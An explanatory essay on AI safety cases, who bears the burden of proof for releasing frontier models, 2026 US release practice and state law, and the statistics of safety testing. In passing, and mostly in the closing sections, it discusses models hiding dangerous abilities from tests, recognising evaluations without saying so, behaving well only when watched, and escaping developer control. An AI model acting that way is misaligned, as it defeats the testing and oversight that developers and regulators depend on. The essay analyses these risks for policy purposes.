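# AI safety cases and the reversed burden of proof, compared with today's release practice

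## Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation, railways and defence write them before they build or run something that could kill people. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

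Much of the appeal of requiring a safety case is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must argue that a model is safe before releasing it. Without that requirement, the burden falls on whoever thinks the model is dangerous. Supporters say this reversal sets a higher standard for release, but whether it does depends on how convincing the argument has to be and who judges it.

The practice began in British nuclear licensing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the practice's formal introduction to 1965, the year of the *Nuclear Installations Act*. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches conditions to nuclear site licences that require licence holders to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

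### The four parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and illustrates these parts with a sketch of a safety case for an imaginary model.

The scope defines which model and which use the argument covers. In the sketch, the model has a trillion parameters, anyone with a free online account can use it, and an AI assistant monitors for misuse and alerts staff. The developer allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work in steps), plus a limited amount of further training. Once the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new safety case.

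The objectives define "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a developer that must show its model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. They expect early safety cases to have looser objectives, such as the model staying below certain capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards.

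Then comes the argument, which breaks the objective into smaller claims, and the evidence for each. The sketch uses what safety researchers call an inability argument: the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Spelled out, that needs at least four sub-claims, and the evidence that Buhl and colleagues list fits them fairly well:

- The developer has found the ways in which such a model could cause harm on this scale. (A risk report, which outsiders have checked.)
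- For each of them there is a level of ability below which the model could not do the harm. (A record of which experts the developer consulted, how, and what they concluded.)
- The model is below every one of those levels today. (Test results, and a report from outside red-teamers, people who try to make the model misbehave.)
- It will stay below them after the improvements that the scope allows for. (A forecast from past trends.)

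If one sub-claim fails, the main claim loses its support, however strong the others are. Excellent test results don't rule out a route to disaster that nobody thought to test. This is why Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must explain why its information is enough, and that relevant information or a checklist of good practices doesn't qualify on its own. Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, complain that work on AI often skips this explanation. They point out that in one early template, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

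Inability arguments were the natural place to start, because developers' published safety policies already contained most of the reasoning. But Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that models would eventually cross the thresholds, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) judges that inability arguments will likely stop being viable for the most capable models. A developer would then have to argue that safeguards keep a dangerous model from doing harm, that the model can be trusted not to do harm, or that other AI systems have verified that it is safe. In 2024, there were no well-established methods for making any of these arguments.

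### Who writes, who reviews, who accepts

Somebody writes the safety case, somebody else ideally reviews it for gaps and mistakes, and somebody decides whether to accept it as good enough for the model to be released. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, draws this process as a chain. The writer sends the document to a red team, which either returns it with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also return it.

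Review and acceptance are easily confused but carry different powers. A reviewer may find serious faults but be unable to stop the release, while a decision-maker can stop it or approve it over the reviewer's objections.

Different bodies can fill the roles. In nuclear power, the company writes the safety case, and a regulator must review and approve it before granting a licence. At an AI company regulating itself, one team could write the case, another could review it, and senior management could decide whether to accept it. The document might look the same in both settings. Buhl and colleagues conclude from other industries that without a capable reviewer, errors and confirmation bias can badly distort a safety case.

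### Burden of proof and standard of proof

Black's Law Dictionary, quoted in the New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, defines the burden of proof partly as determining who loses when there is no evidence or the answer is too hard to find. Prakken and Sartor distinguish the duties that the phrase covers in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*.

The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on a question. A party that doesn't meet this burden loses the point without a full hearing. The burden of persuasion is the duty to have convinced the decision-maker by the time all the evidence is in. If the decision-maker is still in doubt, the party with this burden loses, even if nobody has proved that party wrong.

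The duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade can fall on opposite sides. In a murder trial, a defendant who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that the killing was not self-defence. The same split could occur with AI if a law required developers to hand over their test results but let a regulator block a release only by proving that it was dangerous. The developer would then have the duty to produce evidence, and the regulator would have the duty to persuade.

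Both duties depend on a default, which is the outcome if nobody produces evidence or persuades anyone. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, a special education case excerpted in JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling* (2005), the US Supreme Court began from the ordinary default rule that plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims. For a frontier model, someone has to choose whether the default is release or no release.

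The standard of proof, as distinct from the burden, is how convincing the evidence must be for a party to meet its burden. Civil courts require a claim to be more probable than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A legislature could shift the burden to developers and still leave the standard low. A developer that only had to show its model was more likely than not to be within the risk limit could meet its burden and release a model with an almost even chance of exceeding that limit.

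Prakken and Sartor also describe a tactical burden, which no law assigns. It is the practical need to answer the other side's evidence or risk losing, and it can shift between the sides many times in one trial. A developer faces this burden when an outside tester publishes an alarming result. The burden of persuasion does not shift, so if the exchange ends in doubt, whoever had that burden before still loses.

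Under the *release-unless-shown-dangerous rule*, a developer may release a model unless evidence shows that its risk is too high. Under the *show-safe-first rule*, a developer may release a model only if evidence shows that its risk is low enough.

| | Release-unless-shown-dangerous rule | Show-safe-first rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must produce evidence | Whoever opposes the release | The developer |
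| Who must persuade | Whoever opposes the release | The developer |
| If the question stays open | The developer may release | The developer may not release |
| How convincing the evidence must be | The rule leaves this open | The rule leaves this open |

A reversed burden of proof and today's release practice lead to the same decision when the evidence clearly shows that a system is safe or unsafe. They differ only when the evidence is inconclusive, so the effect of switching depends on how often that happens.

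### Where the claim comes from

The argument for reversing the burden is older than most of the work on AI safety cases. Akash (2023), in an April forum post titled *Reframing the burden of proof*, criticized some of the people who test models for dangerous abilities for assuming a model was safe if they found no danger. Akash wanted developers to be required to provide evidence of safety, which a government or government-approved body would review. Akash argued that tests might never become good enough to catch every danger, particularly in a model that hides what it can do, and that developers should provide the evidence because they have more money, expertise and access than any outside auditor.

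Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) applied the idea to development as well as release, proposing a ban on building models above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer had affirmative evidence of safety. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues explicitly linked the reversed burden to safety cases in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024). They reject treating future frontier models as "safe unless proven unsafe", because testers can easily miss problems and governments may not develop the expertise to find them quickly enough. Under their proposal, governments would set the limits on risk, employ experts and auditors to assess the safety cases, and hold developers liable for safety claims that turn out false.

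*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest version. Under it, a developer must show a regulator that each kind of risk is below a limit the regulator has set. The paper's example limits are one in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for AI systems escaping human control, and one in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. These figures are only illustrations, and the standard is incomplete because they have no time period. One in 100,000 per year is much stricter than one in 100,000 per day.

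Wasil and colleagues are stricter about the kind of evidence required. They want more than "a mere absence of clear evidence of danger" and say the developer should understand how its model works. One test they propose uses two models that give identical answers, one trained to follow instructions and the other to follow them only when it believes someone is watching. The developer would have to tell the two apart by examining only their internal workings. They conceded that research on model internals had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

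Buhl and colleagues, writing a few months later, build the reversal into the safety case itself by having its reader assume that the system is "unsafe unless convincing arguments are made to the contrary". This is a rule for reading a document, and it governs releases only if somebody will actually refuse a release without a convincing argument. In one scheme they consider, developers would be legally required only to produce safety cases, and the regulators who received them would have no power to penalise developers or restrict deployment. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not distinguish between a rule for reading safety cases and a rule for releasing systems. It describes the safety-case approach as moving the burden from finding failures afterwards to proving safety.

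None of these proposals assumed that a company would accept its own argument. Akash, Bengio and colleagues, and Wasil and colleagues all have a government, or someone acting for one, judge it. Buhl and colleagues describe the typical reviewer as an independent third party, but they also allow for an internal reviewer and give the board of directors as an example of a decision-maker. They call outside involvement a goal to strive for, but say there is no need to wait for it.

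Feakins and colleagues object that writers on AI safety cases tend to present a model as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in test flights is only one part of the case. If they are right, a safety case can rest on the same failure to find danger that Akash complained about. Reversing the burden of proof would still help somewhat, because the developer would have to explain why its tests would have caught any danger. Nobody has to explain that under a rule that allows release unless a model is shown to be dangerous.

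The other objection came from readers replying to *Reframing the burden of proof*. One thought "burden of evidence" a better name, expecting that developers would in practice report how much they had spent on red-teaming and that they had found no problems. Another argued that requiring proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt amounts to banning AI development, since nobody knows what such a proof would look like. A lower standard of proof would answer that objection. Bengio and colleagues also reply in part that safety is easier to show for a model with limited abilities, so the burden would not stop all development. Buhl and colleagues accept that the burden could stop sufficiently advanced models, and say that developers should not deploy them until an adequate safety case is possible.

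The AI Security Institute's researchers wrote that nobody yet knew how to produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* still reported no known safety case that a developer could pass on to its customers and that argued a model was harmless in every setting because it was aligned. An aligned model is one whose aims match what people intend. Under a show-safe-first rule, the developer of a very capable model must therefore either hold it back, possibly for a long time, or find a decision-maker willing to accept an incomplete argument.

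## How frontier models are released today

As of the end of 2026, no US law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The company decides whether to release the model. It tests the model, judges how dangerous it is, adds safeguards where it sees a need, and publishes a report. This practice is close to the rule that a model may be released unless it is shown to be dangerous, but companies have promised to hold models back in some circumstances and have sometimes acted on dangers that nobody had demonstrated. In June 2026, one company also had to take its most advanced models offline after a federal order.

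### One release, step by step

A developer's safety framework is its own published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve describe safeguards for released models. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine name conditions under which the company would halt a release. Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks do neither.

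OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes the whole sequence. Suppose OpenAI has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

OpenAI starts with tests it can run at scale. Nobody can safely test whether a model helps people build weapons, so the tests measure proxies, such as performance on related tasks. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate that the model may have reached a capability threshold. A low score can help rule that out. Because a high score does not establish that the model has reached the threshold, OpenAI also considers slower and more expensive evidence, including red-teaming by human experts and tests by outside evaluators.

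OpenAI then compares the results with three tiers of ability. A Tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine does, or gives experts minor help. Compared with the tools available in 2021, a Tier 2 model gives a novice with basic technical training "meaningful" help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI decides the tier by making what it calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, rather than relying on a single score.

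If the model's tier calls for safeguards, OpenAI adds them and estimates the risk that remains. It may release the model only if that risk is acceptable, taking further measures first if needed to reduce it. It also writes down why the risk is acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail, with advice from an internal safety group and, "as available and appropriate", from outside experts.

Finally, OpenAI documents the results in a model report. It publishes details when the model launches, usually in a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. At least every six months, OpenAI decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.

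Read literally, this is stricter than a rule that allows release unless a model is shown to be dangerous. OpenAI may release a model only if it judges the residual risk acceptable, and it must write down its reasons, which is a good part of what a safety case would require. But the framework gives no figure for acceptable risk and no indication of how sure OpenAI must be. It defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, but doesn't specify whether a one-in-a-thousand or one-in-a-million chance of such an incident would be acceptable.

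### Where doubt leads to release

In many frameworks, the developer's duties begin only once it has found a danger. Amazon, as quoted by METR, promises to apply safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a critical threshold, so the promise does not apply if the evaluations are inconclusive. Meta promises to stop development if it judges that a model has reached its critical threshold and that it cannot mitigate the risk. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework does limit release, but only for models that reach a "High" threshold, which the company does not deploy until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

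A developer can also miss an ability that better prompting or tools would bring out, so OpenAI treats a one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing.

The problem is worse for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. One of OpenAI's Tier 2 criteria for this risk is that the model can reliably evade detection across many kinds of evaluation. A model with that ability might hide it from the tests meant to find it, as Akash warned. Reassuring test results are therefore weakest as evidence about the models that would be most worrying.

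Some risks have no set threshold. OpenAI's framework lists harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, among its four kinds of severe risk, but has no tiers for it. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing before release. That may be right, since influence campaigns are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, but it means that people start using the model before OpenAI has the evidence it considers most useful.

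OpenAI's framework doesn't make a release depend on outside experts' agreement. OpenAI "may" ask independent experts to test a model or give an opinion on a planned release, but it can release the model even if an expert thinks the evidence is too thin and advises it to wait.

### What state law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

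- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The law does not set the thresholds or a minimum standard for the safeguards. A framework with high thresholds and light safeguards could therefore satisfy this part of the law if the developer described it honestly and followed it.

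For each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may report that none took part. It must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so the public may get the report at the same time as the model.

SB 53 requires the developer to hand over a summary of its evidence, which is part of the burden of production. The developer bears no burden of persuasion, because it doesn't have to convince any official before releasing the model.

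The law does give the developer's own promises some force. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model with unacceptable residual risk and the company releases one anyway, it has broken state law, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty. As the plaintiff, the Attorney General would ordinarily have to prove the violation, after the model had been released. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that finds its own framework too strict can change it without anyone's consent, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

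None of this forced the leading companies to change their approach. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, defends this approach by arguing that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to know which rules will work. It says that SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, gives government bodies the power to verify their claims, and produces evidence for later laws. That is a reasonable purpose, but a law can fully serve it without preventing any releases.

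New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it governed no release in 2026. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned the law with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

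New York's RAISE Act adds closer supervision once a model is in use. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can write further reporting rules. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amended act, lists these powers but no power to approve or refuse a release.

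Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. But companies release new models several times a year, so a developer could release a model in February and not face its next audit until December.

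### The federal order of June 2026

The federal government has stopped a frontier model, though only after its release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported on June 13 that the company had shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains that Anthropic had no way to limit Fable 5 to US citizens. On June 26 the government let a limited set of vetted users back into Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls.

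During those weeks, the burden of proof was on the developer. The models stayed offline while Anthropic worked to address the government's concerns, and it chose not to challenge the order in court. This case is an exception to the claim that US developers may release any model that nobody has proved dangerous.

But the order fell far short of a rule that developers must show a model is safe before releasing it. It covered only one company's models, which were already on the market. It also relied on export control law, which HSF Kramer notes the government had never before used to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Within a week, Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether the law allowed the order. A legal analysis at Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department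 of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. MLex reported that a senior official later told Congress the block was part of an effort to create standards for evaluating the most powerful new models. If so, the government imposed the burden of proof before deciding what a developer would have to show.

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models for review. The agreements do not require the companies to wait for the government's approval. Still, the department could put considerable pressure on a developer, since it sees these models before release and has shown that it will issue an export order. How much pressure it has applied is not public.

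### Anthropic's draft bill

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to a small number of congressional offices would write the government's burden of proof into federal law. Politico published the leaked, confidential discussion draft on October 16, 2026, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) links to a full copy. Anthropic has since promised to revise at least the part that overrides state laws.

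Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department would then have to petition a federal court to block the model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) identifies the court as the US District Court for the District of Columbia.

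According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the court could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the thresholds as taken directly from California law. The figures do match, but California's SB 53 uses them to determine which risks a developer must assess and report on. The draft would use them to determine which models the government could stop, so the government could not use this procedure to stop a model likely to kill 40 people. The draft also requires the risk to be "imminent", whereas California requires only that it be "material".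 A model that could help someone build a weapon over the next two years might well pose a material risk without posing an imminent one.

The department would also have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

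An evaluator may test a new model and still be unable to tell whether it would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The evaluator has not found an imminent risk, so there may be nothing to report. If the department learns of the uncertainty anyway and goes to court, it has to prove the risk, probably with less access to the model than the developer has. If it fails, the model stays on the market, whereas a rule requiring developers to show safety before release would keep the model off the market on the same test result.

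*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino replying to critics that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. After the events of June, the worry about abuse is hard to dismiss, since an official who can take a company's main product offline without meeting any published standard can also do it for bad reasons.

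Mowshowitz answers that the comparison with workplace safety works against the draft. In that field the government can get a temporary order without notifying the employer, and mistakes are rarely irreversible on the scale that people fear from AI. He would have the government take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, with a quick route to court for the developer. This would address much of Cimino's concern, because a judge would still review the decision. But the model would be unavailable while the judge decides, which could be the most important difference if the model really is dangerous.

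The draft might leave the government with less power than it has now. It would bar any other federal agency from suspending a model, and would bar state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. Cimino says the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers. It is unclear how this fits with the bar on other suspensions, because an export control in June had the effect of a suspension for every customer.

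Anthropic's position has moved since then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation based on five principles, including risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. He also wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

### When a developer cannot rule a danger out

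In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it had not used for any earlier model. Anthropic's safety framework required these protections for a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic applied the stronger protections to Opus 4 without having concluded that the model could do this. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company explained that the model's knowledge in this area had improved so much that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the danger, as it had for every previous model. It continued to study the question with the protections in place. Some of them made it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone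 would need to run a copy. Others were classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous help with such weapons. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released the same day, stayed at the lower level.

Under a rule like Amazon's, which requires safeguards once evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold, Opus 4 would not have needed the extra protections, because its evaluations had not demonstrated that. Anthropic in effect required proof that the model was below the threshold, which reverses the burden of proof. When it couldn't find that proof, it applied the extra protections as if the model were above the threshold.

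OpenAI describes the same practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. OpenAI attributes this to "an abundance of caution" and gives it as an example of the safety margins it has used, but does not promise to do the same every time.

Both companies reversed the burden of proof only on whether the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. When in doubt, they released the model with stronger safeguards, and their frameworks didn't require them to withhold it. Whether this made the public safer depends on how well the safeguards worked, which is a separate claim with its own evidence and doubts. For instance, a classifier might miss a cleverly disguised request. A full show-safe-first rule would also require the developer to show that the safeguards were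 good enough, and would block release if nobody could tell.

A developer also has much less to lose from the partial reversal than from a full one. Classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block harmless questions, but the company can still sell its model. The Opus 4 decision therefore does not show that a company would be equally cautious if doubt meant it could not release the model.

### The baseline

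The rule in the United States at the end of 2026 is therefore a modified version of release-unless-shown-dangerous. A developer may release a frontier model unless it judges the residual risk too high under its own framework, or a government body or court intervenes. The parts of the rule are as follows:

- **Producing evidence.** In California, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases the model. It chooses the tests and the thresholds.
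- **Persuading.** The developer has to satisfy only itself. An outsider who wants to stop the release must persuade the developer, a government body or a court.
- **Doubt about the model's abilities.** The developer may treat the model as dangerous and add safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. The release can still go ahead.
- **Doubt about the safeguards.** The developer decides whether they are good enough, and no law sets the standard.
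- **Doubt that remains among outsiders.** The release goes ahead. The federal government may try to restrict the model, as it did in June 2026, but no published rule determines when it will.

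## What changes when the developer must show safety

At the end of 2026, developers usually release a frontier model even when nobody can resolve a doubt about its safety. If the burden of proof were reversed, an unresolved doubt would block the release. To show the size of this change apart from the developer's own interest in the answer, the comparison below assumes that an outside body with no stake in the release judges the evidence under both rules.

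### Where the two rules disagree

Evidence seldom gives a single figure for a model's risk. Suppose it puts the yearly chance of some disaster between a lower bound, L, and an upper bound, U, and that the highest acceptable chance is r. The two rules look at opposite ends of the range:

- Under the release-unless-shown-dangerous rule, the outside body blocks the model only if L is above r.
- Under the show-safe-first rule, it allows the model only if U is below r.

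If the whole range lies above r, the body blocks the model under either rule. If the whole range lies below r, it allows the model under either. The rules disagree exactly when r lies between L and U. Here are three imaginary models, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year:

| Model | Lower bound | Upper bound | Release-unless-shown-dangerous | Show-safe-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Allow | Allow |
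| B | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 | Block | Block |
| C | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50 | Allow | Block |

Model C may well be safer than model A, but people know less about it. The rule determines who bears the consequences of that uncertainty.

With the same limit and the same bounds, the show-safe-first rule never allows a model that the other rule would block. The gap in strictness grows as the bounds move further apart. The bounds are close together for a familiar machine with a long record, so reversing the burden of proof rarely matters there, but they may be several powers of ten apart for a new kind of AI model.

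An authority could try to get the same protection by leaving the burden on critics and lowering the limit. For model C, this would change nothing until the limit fell below 1 in 50,000, the highest risk critics can show. When a disaster has never happened, the lower bound on its risk is often close to zero, so a stricter limit hardly helps critics.

### What a clean test record can show

The simplest way to get an upper bound is to test the model many times. Suppose testers ask a model for help with a weapon in n different ways and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

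(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. A model that failed once in every 100 attempts on average would pass all 300 only about one time in 20. Testers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to lower that bound to 0.1%.

When a model has passed every test, the lower bound on its failure rate is zero. If developers may release a model unless it is shown to be dangerous, they can therefore release this one after any number of clean tests, including none. If they must first show that the failure rate is below a 1% limit, they need about 300 clean tests before release.

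The same arithmetic works when some tests fail. Suppose the limit is still 1%, testers run 300 tests, and whichever side has the burden of proof must make its case with 95% confidence. With no failures, the outside body allows the model under both rules. With seven or more, it blocks the model under both, because a model within the limit would rarely fail that often. With one to six failures, neither side can make its case, so the decision depends on which side has the burden. After a single failure, for example, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 1.6%.

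A model with a low failure rate can still fail many times if people use it often. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. A model that fails on 0.1% of risky requests and receives ten million of them in a year will fail about 10,000 times.

Limits for catastrophes are far stricter. Buhl and colleagues give an example limit of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. By the 3/n rule, showing through testing alone that a model meets this limit would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Running many copies at once doesn't solve the problem, because each copy would need its own year of realistic use, including the very rare user who wants to kill thousands of people and has the means to try.

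Engineers faced this problem long before frontier AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined the requirement that critical equipment in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They showed that if an observer knows only that a program has run for some time without failing, the observer should give even odds that it will run for as long again. To give even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would first have to see the program run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

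A safety requirement can be sensible even if no feasible amount of testing could show that a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at the required rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

A developer might also cite its past releases as evidence of safety. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a method will succeed next time, after succeeding n times out of n, at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if the observer has no other information. By that formula, ten harmless models would support only an 11-in-12 chance that the next one is harmless. Even this estimate assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful when the developer is releasing it because it can do more.

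Testers can support a stronger safety claim with the same number of tries by dividing a dangerous task into steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a published test of two Gemini models on a four-step task related to self-proliferation, in which an AI system sets itself up and acquires resources without human help. The original testers started each model ten times at the beginning of each step, and it failed every time. Based on those 40 failures, the estimated chance of completing the whole task in one try was below 1 in 2,700. Testers would have needed roughly 10,000 failed tries at the whole task to support a similar figure.

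But the shortcut depends on what happens after a failure in real use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts at individual steps a model could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The test record covers at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps its progress. The calculation also assumes that the model is no better at a step in real use than in the test, which the test does not check.

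Other statistical methods may also help. *SCARCE* (2026) describes direct sampling of very rare AI failures as computationally intractable and proposes estimating them through a series of less rare events. Each such method replaces some tests with assumptions, which the developer has to defend if it must show safety before release. If a system can be released unless it is shown to be dangerous, critics instead have to defend the assumptions they use.

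### When a model recognises the test

The 3/n rule works only if the tests are independent and representative of real use. If testers produce 300 prompts by rewording ten requests, those prompts may provide little more evidence than ten tests, and ten tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to 26%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an assessor who strongly suspects this kind of overlap can lose confidence in the bound.

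Tests of ordinary software can also be unrepresentative, but ordinary software can't detect that it is being tested, and a frontier model often can. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest.

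Developers can't reliably tell whether a model has recognised a test by watching for it to say so. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of tests as tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

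Suppose a model recognises a share s of its tests at random and behaves perfectly in all of those. The recognised tests then show nothing about real use, and the upper bound grows from 3/n to 3/((1 − s) × n). For 300 clean tests:

- If the model recognises none of them, the bound is 1%.
- If it recognises half, the bound is 2%.
- If it recognises 90%, the bound is 10%.
- If it recognises all of them, there is no bound.

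Testers don't know s, so they cannot simply correct for it. The problem is worse if the model is especially good at recognising the tests that matter most, such as requests for help with a pathogen.

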